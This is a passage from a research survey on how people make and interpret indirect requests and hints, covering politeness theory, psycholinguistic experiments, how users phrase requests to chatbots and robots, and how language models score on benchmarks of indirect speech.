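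Brown and Levinson ranked off-record requests as more polite than conventional ones. Blum-Kulka found the opposite among Israeli and American informants, who considered hints less polite than forms like "Could you". She argued that politeness requires clarity as well as a lack of pressure, and a hint leaves the hearer to guess. Brown and Levinson accepted that efficiency might affect such ratings, but did not think the results overturned their ranking. Blum-Kulka's finding is plausible, at least for small favours, because "The file is still closed" can sound more irritable than "Could you open the file?" The anthropologist Judith Irvine learned in a Wolof-speaking community in Senegal that a direct request was more polite than one hedged with remarks about the speaker's wishes or situation.

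Politeness cannot fully explain why people hint, because they also hint when they make threats and offer bribes. Pinker, Nowak and Lee argue in *The logic of indirect speech* (2008) that a hint gives the speaker plausible deniability. They imagine a driver who has run a red light and wants to bribe the police officer, but doesn't know whether the officer is honest. The driver can accept the ticket, offer money outright, or remark that "maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here". A corrupt officer will understand the hint and accept the bribe. An honest officer may understand it too, but will hesitate to make an arrest, since innocent drivers say similar things and a court would want proof.

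Let *q* be the proportion of honest officers, and let *b*, *t* and *a* be the costs to the driver of the bribe, the ticket and an arrest. The last column assumes *q* = 0.5, *b* = $50, *t* = $200 and *a* = $5,000.

| What the driver does | Expected cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the ticket | *t* | $200 |
| Hints at a bribe | *qt* + (1 − *q*)*b* | $125 |
| Offers a bribe outright | *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* | $2,525 |

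When some officers are honest and some are corrupt, a hint is the driver's best choice, provided that corrupt officers act on vaguer remarks than honest ones do. If both groups responded identically, and in proportion to how direct the driver was, the best choice would always be either silence or an outright offer.

An unwelcome request can be embarrassing even when it carries no legal risk. Pinker and colleagues describe a restaurant critic assigned to bribe his way to a table without a reservation. The worst he faced was a refusal, yet the prospect made him very anxious, and he resorted to phrases like "I hope you can fit us in". Lee and Pinker, in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, generalise from such cases to ordinary requests, which can carry the same pattern of risks as the bribe whenever the relationship between two people implicitly rules them out. For example, a new employee who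 can't comfortably tell the director to carry a box can remark that it is heavy.

People hint even when the meaning is obvious, as when someone invites a friend up to see his etchings after dinner. Pinker and colleagues explain this by common knowledge, which two people have when both know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. An explicit proposition would make what he wants common knowledge. After the hint, the friend may be almost certain what he meant, but if she declines, both can act as though he only wanted to show her some pictures.

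The model is a proof that hinting can benefit the speaker under certain conditions, but it doesn't establish that people hint for this reason. It fits bribes and propositions better than an explanation based on politeness does. Deniability also puts the hearer at a disadvantage, because the speaker can later deny having permitted what they hinted at.

### Whether a hint is a request

Perrault and Allen describe a customer who asks a store clerk "Where are the steaks?" and gets the reply "How many do you want?" The clerk infers that the customer wants steaks and decides to fetch them, although the customer may have meant to fetch them herself. People often help in this way without being asked, or without any words at all.

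If Bertolet is right, a hint is never a request, and an assistant that opens the file for the manager is only being helpful, like the clerk. The card game doesn't settle this, because Lamm and Eric recorded whether the partner responded, and a partner who wants to win has a reason to fetch the five of hearts whether or not the message was meant as a command.

Perrault and Allen's answer is to separate what the hearer works out from what the speaker intends him to work out. Let *P* be "the hearer opens the file", and let B and W stand for "believes" and "wants". A merely helpful hearer has reached this conclusion:

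B(hearer, W(speaker, *P*))

He believes that the speaker wants him to open the file. A hearer who has recognised a request has reached a longer one:

B(hearer, W(speaker, B(hearer, W(speaker, *P*))))

The hearer believes that the speaker wants him to realise that she wants him to open the file. An example from Grice shows why it matters that she wants him to realise this. A man who wants a greedy visitor to leave might throw a coin out of the window, expecting the visitor to run after it. This may work, but the man hasn't asked the visitor to go.

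By this standard, some hints are requests. The parent who says "It's getting late" wants the child to realise that it is time for bed because the parent says so. The host may be more like the man with the coin, and prefer the guests to think that leaving was their own idea. There is also linguistic evidence that some hints are requests. Perrault and Allen, following Sadock, note that "please" can begin a sentence only if the speaker is conveying a request. "Please, it's cold in here" is acceptable, but it would make no sense as a mere report of the temperature.

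The program attributed a request whenever it could, unless the longer line of reasoning led to several incompatible actions. In that case it chose the simpler, helpful reading, because the speaker could not have counted on the hearer to choose the right action. Under this rule, the manager has made no request if opening the file and reading the figures aloud are equally likely. That seems too strict, because she may want the assistant to do something about the figures and not care what. Similarly, a person who says "Please, it's cold in here" may be equally happy with a blanket or a closed window.

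Perrault and Allen report the philosopher Stephen Schiffer's argument that no fixed number of layers is enough, and that speaker and hearer must mutually believe that the speaker's intention has been recognised. But if Pinker and colleagues are right, people often hint precisely to avoid such common knowledge, so that they can deny having asked. If a driver hints at a bribe and a corrupt officer understands and accepts, Schiffer's condition implies that the driver might not have asked for anything, which is hard to believe. The two-layer definition handles this case better, and Bertolet could still be right about many other remarks.

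The hearer often can't tell whether a hint is a request or just information, and the difference matters mainly when he does nothing. An assistant that does nothing has ignored the manager if she was making a request, but has only been less helpful than it could have been if she was giving information. People often avoid this problem by making an offer. When a guest says "It's cold in here" and the host replies "Shall I shut the window?", she can say "Oh, would you?" and neither has to decide whether she had asked.

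## How people understand the two kinds

Searle's ten steps and Perrault and Allen's program show how a hearer could get from a question or a remark to a request, but not whether people do it that way. To find out, psychologists have timed readers, telephoned shops, tracked eye movements and scanned brains. Their results matter for judging language models, since it would be unfair to mark a model down for hesitating where people do too.

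### Does the literal meaning come first?

Clark and Lucy (1975), in *Understanding what is meant from what is said*, argued that a hearer first constructs the literal meaning of a sentence and only afterwards reaches the meaning that the speaker wants to convey. With "Can you open the file?", the hearer would:

1. understand the sentence as a question about ability;
2. compare this reading with the context;
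3. if it doesn't fit, derive a request, using Grice's assumption of cooperation or some other social convention;
4. respond to the request.

The rival view, direct access, holds that a hearer with enough context can understand the request without first considering the sentence as a question.

Clark and Schunk (1980), in *Polite responses to polite requests*, point out an intermediate possibility, that hearers work out both meanings but not necessarily one after the other. Searle's derivation is compatible with this, because a request can depend logically on a question even if the hearer doesn't grasp the question first.

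If hearers work out the literal meaning first, they should take longer to understand a sentence as a request than as a question. A test that finds no such delay is evidence against Clark and Lucy's account, but it can't show whether hearers skip the literal meaning or work it out at the same time as the request.

### Reading with and without a story

Clark and Lucy's results fitted their model, but they had tested sentences in isolation. *Spilling the beans on understanding and memory for idioms in conversation* (Gibbs, 1980) describes a 1979 experiment in which people read sentences with or without a story, then judged a paraphrase of each. Without a story, they took longer over indirect requests than over literal uses, as Clark and Lucy would predict. With a story, they took longer over the literal uses. Gibbs concluded that the original delay came from the missing context, not from an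 extra stage of processing.

In a second experiment with stories, people even took longer over the direct request "Do not open the window" than over "Must you open the window?", which asks for the same thing. The "not" may have slowed them down. A story can also lead readers to expect a request before they reach the sentence, in which case the times partly reflect that expectation.

Gibbs then tested idioms, which resemble conventional requests in having a familiar meaning beyond the literal one. He gave 48 students sentences such as "He's singing a different tune". In a story about a president's broken promise, it meant that the man had changed his mind. In a story about a singer on the radio, it meant that he was singing another song. Students took about 3.4 seconds to read an idiomatic use and judge its paraphrase, and 4.3 seconds for a literal use. They rejected the correct literal paraphrase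 51% of the time without a story and 8% of the time with one. So people tend to take a stock phrase in its usual sense when it appears out of context, and can miss the literal sense. A reader who did the same with "Can you open the file?" would mistake it for a request when the speaker was only asking about the software.

Familiarity therefore seems to matter more than literalness, and people should process the two kinds of indirect request differently. *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (Clark, 1979) reports a comparison by Schweller that supports this. People understood highly conventional forms faster as requests than as literal questions or statements, but they were faster with the literal reading when the sentence was not one that speakers conventionally use for requesting.

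### Nine hundred and fifty telephone calls

Clark wanted to know whether people who comply with an indirect request also take its literal question seriously. A woman telephoned 950 businesses around San Francisco, asked each a single question and wrote down the reply. A merchant who hears "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?" can respond to only the request ("Six"), only the literal question ("Yes"), or both ("Yes, six").

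The table shows some of the results, leaving out the few replies that Clark could not classify. The credit-card figures cover only restaurants that accepted the cards in question. (A fifth is a bottle size.)

| What the caller said | Answered the literal question | Gave the closing time, price, rate or list of cards |
|---|---|---|
| "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?" | 0% | 100% |
| "Would you mind telling me what time you close tonight?" | 24% | 100% |
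| "Do you close before seven tonight?" | 72% | 86% |
| "Could you tell me the price for a fifth of Jim Beam?" | 16% | 100% |
| "Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5?" (or $6) | 54% | 78% |
| "Can you tell me what the interest is on your regular savings account?" | 16% | 100% |
| "Are you able to tell me what the interest is…?" | 35% | 96% |
| "Do you accept credit cards?" | 84% | 55% |
| "Do you accept Master Charge cards?" | 100% | 6% |

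"Do you close before seven tonight?" is a strong hint if the caller wants to know the closing time. Most merchants understood it, but 14% of them asked her to repeat it or checked what she meant ("The time we close?"). Nobody did this with the two conventional forms. When merchants answered yes to the hint about the whiskey, 70% of them used the word "yes", but with the conventional forms they mostly said "yeah" or "sure", as if the question were a formality.

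These hints differ from the formulas in more than conventionality. They are less explicit about what the caller wants, and the caller is less likely to already know the answer to the literal question. Clark avoided this problem in the calls to banks by comparing "Can you tell me" with "Are you able to tell me", which differ only in form. Clerks answered the literal question about twice as often when asked "Are you able to tell me". Only 8% answered it when asked "Can you please tell me". These results match the difference between "can" and "able" that linguists had noticed in the grammar of "please".

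A merchant who says "Yes, six" has apparently understood both the question and the request. Ruytenbeek, Ostashchenko and Kissine (2017), in *Indirect request processing, sentence types and illocutionary forces*, object that the "yes" may be part of a routine exchange, said without considering the question. One of Clark's results supports them. Of the seven merchants who answered the literal question in "Would you mind telling me…?", six said yes, which literally means that they did mind. Clark suggests that they were answering an easier question, "Will you tell me?" But if "yes" were only a reflex, it should be most common after the most familiar formulas, and Clark found it was rarest after those.

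Manners also affect the figures. When Stanford students asked other students face to face "Could you tell me the time?", 47% included an answer to the literal question, far more than among merchants on the telephone. A merchant who said only "Six" may still have understood the literal question. The percentages therefore measure how often people thought they should answer it, not how often they worked out the literal meaning.

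Clark nevertheless gave up the model he had proposed with Lucy. He came to think that hearers work out the literal and indirect meanings together, from the wording, the plausibility of the literal reading and the speaker's likely plans. If a taxi passenger says "Will you take me to Grand Central Station?", the driver can guess the request from the station's name, and then needs the rest of the sentence to rule out "Is this Grand Central Station?"

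### Politeness and eye movements

Clark and Schunk used politeness ratings to test whether people register the literal meaning of an indirect request. Thirty students rated 18 ways of asking for the same sort of information, from 1 (very polite) to 7 (very impolite). Forms that literally ask permission, such as "May I ask you where Jordan Hall is?", averaged 2.16. "Shouldn't you tell me where Jordan Hall is?", which implies that the hearer has failed in a duty, averaged 5.77. This difference suggests that people do register the literal meaning, because they should have found the sentences equally polite if they understood them all simply as "tell me where Jordan Hall is".

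Clark and Schunk admit that a defender of direct access could reply that speakers learn each formula's level of politeness along with the formula. But they find it suspicious that these levels follow the literal meanings so closely. However, the students rated the sentences at leisure, so the experiment doesn't show whether people consider the literal meaning when someone makes a request in everyday conversation.

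To observe how people choose between the two readings, Ruytenbeek and colleagues showed 41 French speakers a grid of coloured shapes with "yes" and "no" buttons and played sentences such as "Can you move the red circle to the left of the yellow rectangle?" Participants could answer by clicking a button or comply by moving the shape, and nothing in the task favoured either. Some sentences used *pouvez-vous* ("can you"), which had served as a request in 68% of cases in a collection of French texts. Others used *est-il possible de* ("is it possible to"), which had done so in only 14.5%.

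People moved the shape more often after "can you" than after "is it possible to". When they moved it, they took about 3.0 seconds after "can you", 2.9 after "is it possible to" and 2.8 after an imperative, differences too small to be statistically reliable. They also hardly glanced at the buttons, which suggests they weren't considering a yes or no answer. When they answered the question instead, they took 4.7 seconds after "can you" and 4.4 after "is it possible to", compared with 3.7 for an ordinary question that couldn't be a request.

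This experiment provides the best evidence of these against literal-first processing, because the context did not push people towards interpreting the words as a request and the experiment included an imperative for comparison. A short delay is still possible, since the range of uncertainty for each indirect form was more than a second wide. Both French forms name the action, so the result doesn't extend to hints.

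Clark and Lucy's fixed sequence is therefore probably wrong for conventional requests. It is less clear whether people work out the literal question alongside the request, and this may vary with the wording and the occasion.

### Hints take more work

Researchers on both sides give the literal meaning a larger role in hints than in conventional requests. Clark and Schunk think a hearer can't take "It's late, isn't it?" as a request for the time without knowing what the speaker literally meant. Ruytenbeek and colleagues reject the literal-first account of "Is it possible to", but they find it plausible that a hearer understands "It's cold in here" as a statement and infers the request from that.

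Trott and Bergen (2018), in *Individual Differences in Mentalizing Capacity Predict Indirect Request Comprehension*, review evidence that hints are harder to understand than conventional indirect requests. Gibbs (1981) and Holtgraves (1994) both found that people read hints more slowly. Tromp, Hagoort and Meyer (2016) found that people's pupils, which widen with mental effort, widened more for a hint than for the same kind of sentence meant literally. Even so, some children can infer an unstated request at three or four. Stewart, Le-luan and colleagues (2017) found in *Comprehension of indirect requests is influenced by their degree of imposition* that the size of the favour also affects comprehension.

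Part of the extra work may be thinking about the speaker's mind, which psychologists call mentalizing. In 2012 van Ackeren and colleagues scanned people's brains while presenting them with sentences such as "It's so hot here" alongside a picture of either a stuffy room, where the sentence could be a request, or a desert, where it could not. Regions associated with mentalizing were more active when the sentence could be a request. Trott and Bergen point out that the experimenters asked participants on every trial whether the speaker wanted something from them, which may have prompted them to think about the speaker when they otherwise wouldn't have. They add that activity in these regions doesn't establish that people use mentalizing to interpret the sentence.

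### The broken heater

Trott and Bergen's own experiments test this more directly by changing only what the speaker knows. Participants read eight short passages, each ending in a remark such as "It's cold in here". Every passage included an obstacle to the obvious request, such as a broken heater, and participants always knew about it. In one version the speaker was present when the obstacle was revealed, and in the other the speaker was absent. Participants then chose between two paraphrases of the remark, an explicit request and a mere comment or complaint.

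A speaker who doesn't know that the heater is broken may well be asking someone to turn it on, but one who knows is unlikely to be. Readers' choices depended on what the speaker could know. If readers had relied only on their own knowledge, they would have treated both versions alike, because they knew in both that the heater was broken. In a further experiment, the size of the effect varied from person to person, and readers' mentalizing ability helped explain the variation. Both findings held when Trott and Bergen measured the interpretation in another way.

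The first result is good evidence that people use the speaker's beliefs to interpret hints, because the remark and the room stay the same. The second is a correlation, so people who are better at inferring mental states may just be more careful readers. Participants also had to choose between two paraphrases, while a listener could leave both readings open, for instance by asking "Do you want the heater on?"

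People don't always take the speaker's point of view. In other experiments that Trott and Bergen review, readers who could reliably tell that a message was sarcastic made more mistakes predicting how someone without their information would read it, and time pressure made such errors worse. Understanding an indirect request may not always require mentalizing. Autistic children, who often have difficulty representing what others know, had trouble with irony in a study by Deliens and colleagues (2018) but understood both conventional and non-conventional requests. In another study, autistic children sometimes complied with indirect requests more reliably than other children did. A child who knows that people complain about cold rooms when they want the window shut can often recognize the request without thinking about what this particular speaker believes.

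### How much agreement to expect

People also agree less about hints than about conventional requests. In Orsini and Brunato's *Direct and Indirect Interpretations of Speech Acts*, 21 Italians rated possible interpretations of many kinds of indirect remarks. Their agreement was 0.72 on conventional items and 0.60 on non-conventional ones, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Clark's calls give a better idea of what such disagreement means in practice, because his merchants were doing their jobs and not filling in a questionnaire. All the merchants who gave a usable answer to "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?" told the caller the time. After "Do you accept credit cards?", 24 of the 44 restaurants that did accept them went on to say which, and 20 did not. If we pick two of these restaurants at random, the chance that they did the same thing is

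(24/44)² + (20/44)² ≈ 0.50

A model that always listed the cards would agree with 55% of the restaurants, and no fixed policy could do better. Some of the variation among restaurants was reasonable because they accepted different numbers of cards. Those that took only one card always named it, since a bare "yes" would have misled the caller, but only 60% of those that took all five said so.

Clark thinks the restaurateurs were probably all uncertain whether the caller wanted a list, and some added it in case it was useful, rather than half being sure she wanted one and half being sure she didn't. He also suggests that the speaker can be the uncertain one. Someone who asks "What did you think of *Vanity Fair*?" as a hint that a friend should return the book to the library may be only half serious, and happy for the friend to take the hint or just talk about the novel. In that case the friend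 has no single correct answer to find, even if a test marks one reading as right.

So it's reasonable to expect a model to agree with people almost every time on "Could you tell me what time you close?", but not on hints. For a hint, a tester can compare the model's spread of answers with people's, or change one fact, as Trott and Bergen did with the heater, and check that the model's answer changes in the right direction. Matching the average person isn't always the right goal, because the average includes readers who overlooked that the speaker had been out of the room. An assistant that kept track of who knew about the heater would interpret the remark better than those readers, even though it would agree with them less.

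## How people phrase requests to machines

A model that correctly interprets "Can you open the file?" but misses hints will fail more often the more its users hint. Researchers have counted indirect requests in chatbot conversations and robot experiments, but they seldom count hints separately.

### What people type to a chatbot

*How To Do Things With Prompts*, by the linguists Kristina Šekrst and Virna Karlić, compares 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly. Language models labelled the prompts, and Šekrst and Karlić checked the labels and corrected any errors.

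Almost every prompt was a directive: 97.7% in 2023 and 98.4% in 2025. The rest were greetings, thanks and the like. Indirect directives rose from 34.3% of all directives to 41.7%. But the direct ones include plain questions such as "Who wrote this song?", which make up about a third of all directives and ask only for information. If we leave those out and count only requests to perform a task, 51% were already indirect in 2023, and 61% were in 2025:

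| What the user typed | Example | 2023 (661 requests) | 2025 (675 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | "Translate the song." | 49% | 39% |
| Statement | "I need this song translated." | 26% | 29% |
| Question | "Can you translate this song?" | 13% | 8% |
| Fragment | "translate song" | 6% | 13% |
| Pasted material and nothing else | the lyrics | 6% | 11% |

The mix of indirect forms changed too. Questions like "Can you translate this?" fell from 24.8% of indirect directives to 12.4%, while fragments rose from 12.5% to 21.7% and bare pasted material from 11.3% to 18.3%.

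The largest change was that users named the action they wanted less often, leaving it unnamed in 37.1% of task requests in 2023 and 52.0% in 2025. Part of this rise comes from follow-up messages such as "Try again", which depend on earlier messages and were more common in the 2025 sample. But the share also rose among opening messages, from 32.4% to 44.6%.

Šekrst and Karlić think that users have learned how much the system can work out from very little. They rule out politeness as the reason for the growth in indirect forms, because a chatbot has no face to protect and because politeness markers fell from 16.2% of directives to 10.9%. The second reason is weaker than it looks, since they count "could you" as a politeness marker, so the declines in polite wording and in questions partly overlap. *Mind the Gap* (2025) offers some independent support. It finds that messages to human agents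 are 14.5% more polite and formal than messages to language-model assistants, but not significantly more or less explicit. People seem to be less polite to a machine without stating their wishes any more fully.

The sample has about a thousand prompts from each year, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise of seven percentage points in indirect directives. A change in who uses ChatGPT could explain it, because the service gained many users between the two years. People may also choose to share conversations that went well or amused them. Šekrst and Karlić didn't calculate how often annotators working separately would have agreed, an omission that matters most for judgements such as whether a prompt names an action.

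Their findings may not hold for technical users either, since they found the opposite trends in a preliminary sample of prompts from an online forum about ChatGPT. Guides to prompt-writing also generally recommend long, explicit instructions. Programmers don't always follow this advice. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes Tang and colleagues' analysis of 11,579 sessions with coding assistants, in which developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and instead refined their requests as they went.

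### Where the hints are

None of these percentages measures the share of hints, because the study's categories "indirect" and "implicit" don't match the distinction between conventional indirect requests and hints. If a user has been translating passages and types "to English" under the next one, Šekrst and Karlić count this as indirect. But she has only shortened "translate this to English". Her message is neither a conventional indirect request nor a hint, because it doesn't ask a question or state a fact. The same is true of material pasted without an instruction.

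Some of the statements, such as "I need this song translated", are close to set formulas, while others, such as "Here's the song", may be hints. The published totals don't separate the two, so they give only rough limits. In 2025, conventional indirect requests made up at least 8% of task requests, counting only the questions, and about 36% if every statement was also a formula. Hints in the form of statements could have made up between almost none and 29%.

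People who work with agents also make statements to report that something has gone wrong. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) sorts users' messages into ten categories, including one for reporting broken or incorrect work and another for requesting changes to work that basically functions. A programmer who types "The export button does nothing" doesn't name an action, but if the agent built the button, she almost certainly wants it fixed.

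### Ordering from a robot

Experiments with robots let researchers vary the setting and see what people do when an indirect request fails. In *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!*, Williams, Thames and colleagues (2018) had 49 people give orders to a small wheeled robot that an experimenter secretly controlled. Some ordered food in a mock restaurant, and others told the robot which towers of cans to knock down. The robot carried out indirect requests for half the participants and took them literally for the rest, answering "I need a salad" with "Thank you for sharing that interesting fact" and then "Please tell me your order."

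Indirect requests made up 52% of the 295 utterances that concerned the task, but the share varied widely by setting. On average, people phrased 75% of their utterances indirectly in the restaurant and only 16% when knocking down towers of cans. People have stock phrases for ordering food, such as "Could I get" and "I'll have", but not for knocking down towers. The researchers had prepared literal replies to eight types of indirect request, all of them stock phrases of this kind, so the 52% figure is little evidence about hints. It also isn't directly comparable with the chatbot figures, because the robot obeyed a bare "salad" just as it obeyed an imperative, whereas Šekrst and Karlić would have classed that word as an indirect fragment.

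Many people kept using indirect requests after the robot failed to understand them. The median participant phrased 40% of utterances indirectly with the robot that took requests literally, compared with 100% with the robot that understood indirect requests. One customer tried about ten ways of asking for water, including "May you please bring me one water?", before "My order is water" worked. The customer then used "My order is" to order two cakes and some noodles.

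For this reason, Williams and colleagues don't think they have shown that people prefer indirect requests even with a robot that can't understand them. If participants had known the robot's limits from the start, they might never have tried indirect requests. Seven of those who had faced the literal robot said they would be more direct next time, and one of them promised to speak "very literally, not like a human".

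Briggs, Williams and Scheutz (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Understand Indirect Speech Acts in Task-Based Interactions*, also found that people tend to phrase instructions to robots indirectly, especially in settings with established social conventions. This provides only limited confirmation because their paper includes an early analysis of data from the same restaurant experiment. They also built a system that could interpret every indirect request their participants had made, which was feasible partly because people use a limited set of standard phrasings.

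### What a literal-minded partner costs

Across the restaurant and tower tasks in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, participants needed a median of six utterances to complete the task with the literal robot and four with the other robot. In *Can you pass that tool?*, Zhang, Ratnayake and colleagues (2025) studied a closer kind of cooperation. Thirty-six people worked across a table from a robot with a head and an arm, building a structure from foam bricks, sorting cubes and polishing a block. One experimenter controlled the robot's arm and another controlled its speech. The robot acted on indirect requests for half the participants, but only on imperatives for the rest. When someone in the second group asked "Can you move it to here please?", it answered "Yes, I can do that" and stayed still.

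Participants who worked with the robot that understood indirect requests gave higher ratings on all four measures. The estimates below come from a statistical model of the ratings and are not points on the questionnaire. An estimate of zero would mean that this ability made no difference to the ratings.

| What participants rated | Estimated effect of understanding | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
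| How fluently the team worked | 0.96 | 0.17 to 1.75 |
| Whether they and the robot shared a goal | 2.31 | 1.02 to 3.60 |
| Trust in the robot's performance | 1.11 | 0.14 to 2.07 |
| How human-like the robot was | 2.71 | 1.39 to 4.03 |

The evidence for fluency and trust is weaker than for the other two measures, since both intervals come close to zero. All four measures are impressions, and the robot that understood never mistook what people meant, because a person was interpreting their words for it. A real system that sometimes acted on remarks that weren't requests might lose some of that trust. The other robot was also unusually unhelpful, since it said it could do something and then didn't do it. A robot that replied "Do you want me to move it?" would probably have done better.

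Zhang and colleagues interviewed all participants afterwards but didn't count indirect requests. People who had worked with the literal robot often thought its speech recognition was at fault and repeated the same indirect request slowly, word by word. Some slipped back into "Can you" without noticing, even after they had understood what was wrong. Politeness was the most common reason people gave for using indirect requests, by which they mainly meant "Can you". They used hints and other non-conventional forms when they were confident that the robot already shared their understanding of the task. For example, one participant who had just asked the robot to turn the block so that a new side faced her needed only to say "And the last one please".

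Some participants said they were more direct when typing to a chatbot, because writing gave them time to compose an instruction and they felt less need to be polite to a screen. If they are typical, people will make more conventional indirect requests when speaking to a voice assistant than when typing to a chatbot.

### A robot arm and a human partner

*Differences in Interaction Patterns and Perception for Teleoperated and Autonomous Humanoid Robots* (2017) tested whether people hint less to machines than to each other. Bennett, Williams and colleagues had 33 people teach an arrangement of boxes and cans to both a person and a robot. They found no difference in the proportion of instructions that people phrased indirectly. However, among the 17 participants who believed the robot was autonomous, 12 used at least one indirect request with the human and only 5 did with the robot. Among those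 who believed a person was controlling the robot, the two numbers were about equal. This contrast narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it is suggestive at best.

Coelho, Sanchez-Stockhammer and colleagues (2026) compared how people phrase directives to a robot and to another person in *Do we mitigate face-threatening acts even when communicating with faceless robotic arms?* Seven German speakers assembled an IKEA shelf with a robot arm, and six others did so in pairs. Conventional indirect requests made up 15.2% of directives to the robot and 6.9% of those to a human. Non-conventional indirect requests made up 1.5% of directives to the robot and 16.7% of those to a human.

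It would be easy to conclude that people say "Can you" to robots and hint to humans. But more than half the directives between humans were questions that needed only a spoken answer, such as "Is everything okay?" Without those, the counts are:

| Form of request | To the robot arm | To a human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 205 (79%) | 15 (47%) |
| Conventional indirect | 50 (19%) | 5 (16%) |
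| Non-conventional indirect | 5 (2%) | 12 (38%) |

The difference nearly disappears for conventional requests but remains for non-conventional ones. However, few of the non-conventional requests are hints in the sense used here. Eleven of the twelve between humans were proposals such as "I would say each of us does one side", which names the action. Coelho and colleagues class "That is enough" as direct, although it is a statement from which the hearer has to infer that he should stop. There were only three human pairs, so one talkative partner could account for much of the last row.

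The evidence that people are blunter with the robot is stronger. German speakers can give instructions with a bare infinitive, as recipes and prohibition signs do. Participants used this form 47 times with the robot arm and never with each other. But they also said "please" to the arm seven times and never to a human partner, so they hadn't dropped politeness altogether.

### Why a remark to an assistant is probably a request

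People mostly open a chatbot because they want something from it, whereas friends often talk just for company, so a remark typed to an assistant is more likely to be a request than the same remark between friends. In 2025, Šekrst and Karlić counted 195 statements that were requests and only 16 prompts of any form that were not. At least 92% of the statements were therefore requests, even if all 16 of the other prompts were statements.

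That figure is probably too high, because the labelling rules treated every prompt as a directive unless it was mainly social. A user who types "I'm a beginner" in answer to the chatbot's question is giving information, but the rules have no category for that. Using a different scheme, *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) finds "No Clear Task" in 10% to 13% of the material from three large collections of chatbot conversations. A safer estimate may be that about 90% of messages to a chatbot are requests.

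The effect of the setting follows from Bayes' rule, in which the odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds that this remark is a request = odds that any message is a request × (how common such remarks are among requests ÷ how common they are among other messages)

"This paragraph is very long" can be a request to shorten the paragraph, but people who want that usually say so more plainly. Suppose, then, that such remarks are three times as common among other messages as among requests. If 90% of messages to a machine are requests, the odds that a message is a request are 9 to 1 before considering the wording and 3 to 1 afterwards, so the remark has a 75% chance of being a request. Nobody seems to have measured the rate among friends, but if one message in five were a request, the same remark would have only an 8% chance of being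 one.

A high base rate of requests helps an assistant recognise that a hint such as "This paragraph is long" is a request, but not work out what the user wants done. The user may want the paragraph shortened, split in two or summarised. Whether an agent should pick one and go ahead depends partly on how much harm a wrong guess would do.

The rate also has to come from the right setting. Developers who estimate it from their own agents' logs may be counting text that users didn't write. *RealSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that more than half of the opening prompts recorded as the user's contained text that an agent or another program had supplied. The rate for chatbots would be badly wrong for the assistant in the finance manager's meeting room, where the microphone picks up everything people say to one another and very little of it is meant for the software.

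## How well models recognise each kind

Researchers usually test recognition by giving a model a short story that ends in a remark and asking it to choose between or rate several interpretations. This is easier than real use in one respect, because one of the interpretations names the action, and models get no such list in real use. The list helps more with hints than with formulas such as "Can you open the file?", which name the action anyway. If models do worse on hints even in these tests, the difference in real use is probably larger.

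### An early test, with and without the story

*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) compared seven models with 374 people on seven tasks, including indirect speech, irony and metaphor. In one of the 20 items on indirect speech, Nate is about to leave the house when his wife points at a full bag of garbage and asks, "Are you going out?" Of the four possible answers, the correct one is that she wants him to take the garbage out, and the literal one is that she wants to know his plans. The other two, one of which is that she wants him to bring his friends over, are wrong on any reading.

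The smallest models, with well under a billion parameters, did no better than guessing. The largest beat chance on nearly every task and came close to human performance on some. Most of their errors were literal answers, which suggests that they interpreted the words correctly but missed what the speaker meant.

All seven models are long out of date, but one of the study's checks still matters for newer tests. Hu and colleagues removed the stories and gave 30 new participants and the three best models only the remark and the question about it. Accuracy fell most on irony, as expected, because "It is so pleasant here" can mean opposite things in different situations. It fell much less on indirect speech, for both people and models. Hu and colleagues suggest that some indirect requests, such as "I am getting cold", are so conventional that a hearer hardly needs the context.

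Under the definitions used here, "I am getting cold" is a hint, but Ruytenbeek's point about "It's cold in here" also applies to it, and a hearer can guess the request from such a familiar complaint alone. The test's format may also have helped, because participants saw the questions grouped by kind and could have noticed that the literal answer was never right. In either case, a model can get such an item right without using the context.

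The same models also did reasonably well on most tasks when Hu and colleagues shuffled the words of the story. Apparently the models relied heavily on which words the story contained. In Nate's case that would be enough to find the right answer, because "garbage" appears in only one of the four options.

Hu and colleagues also suggest how a model could learn from text to interpret hints. Books rarely explain that a character who said "It's cold in here" was making a request, but they may well describe somebody then closing the window. A model would learn most from such passages about the hints that writers use most often, and little about a remark that is a request only in one meeting room.

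### Formulas and hints in Italian

Orsini and Brunato designed the INDIR-IT benchmark to compare hints with formulas. It is the source of the ratings in which Italians agreed less about hints than about formulas. In each of its 100 short stories, Fausto says something to Margherita. Forty stories end with a non-conventional remark. The other 60 use 30 formulas, such as "Puoi guidare?" ("Can you drive?"), each in one story that favours the indirect meaning and one that favours the literal meaning.

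Raters score four interpretations of each remark from 1 (not plausible) to 5 (very plausible). They can give both the literal and indirect readings high scores, which suits hints because a speaker can mean both. The 21 human raters worked in three groups of seven. Each person rated 27 stories and never saw the same formula twice. To keep the questionnaires short, Orsini and Brunato collected human ratings for only 21 of the 40 non-conventional remarks.

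The table gives the average score for the indirect reading, then for the literal one. The last column covers the 21 remarks that people rated.

| Rater | Formula, story favours indirect reading | Formula, story favours literal reading | Non-conventional remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.64 / 2.57 | 3.60 / 3.58 | 4.22 / 3.33 |
| GPT-4o | 4.90 / 2.87 | 4.03 / 4.03 | 4.76 / 3.24 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.23 / 2.27 | 3.50 / 3.10 | 3.44 / 2.89 |
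| Llama 3 8B | 4.90 / 3.80 | 4.27 / 4.53 | 3.39 / 4.39 |

All three models recognised the formulas. On the non-conventional remarks, GPT-4o scored the indirect reading higher than people did, while Gemini and Llama scored it much lower. But Gemini gave lower scores to almost everything, so the gap between the scores for the indirect and literal readings is a fairer comparison. People favoured the indirect reading of these remarks by 0.89 points, GPT-4o by 1.52 and Gemini by 0.55. Llama, the smallest of the three models, favoured the literal reading by one point.

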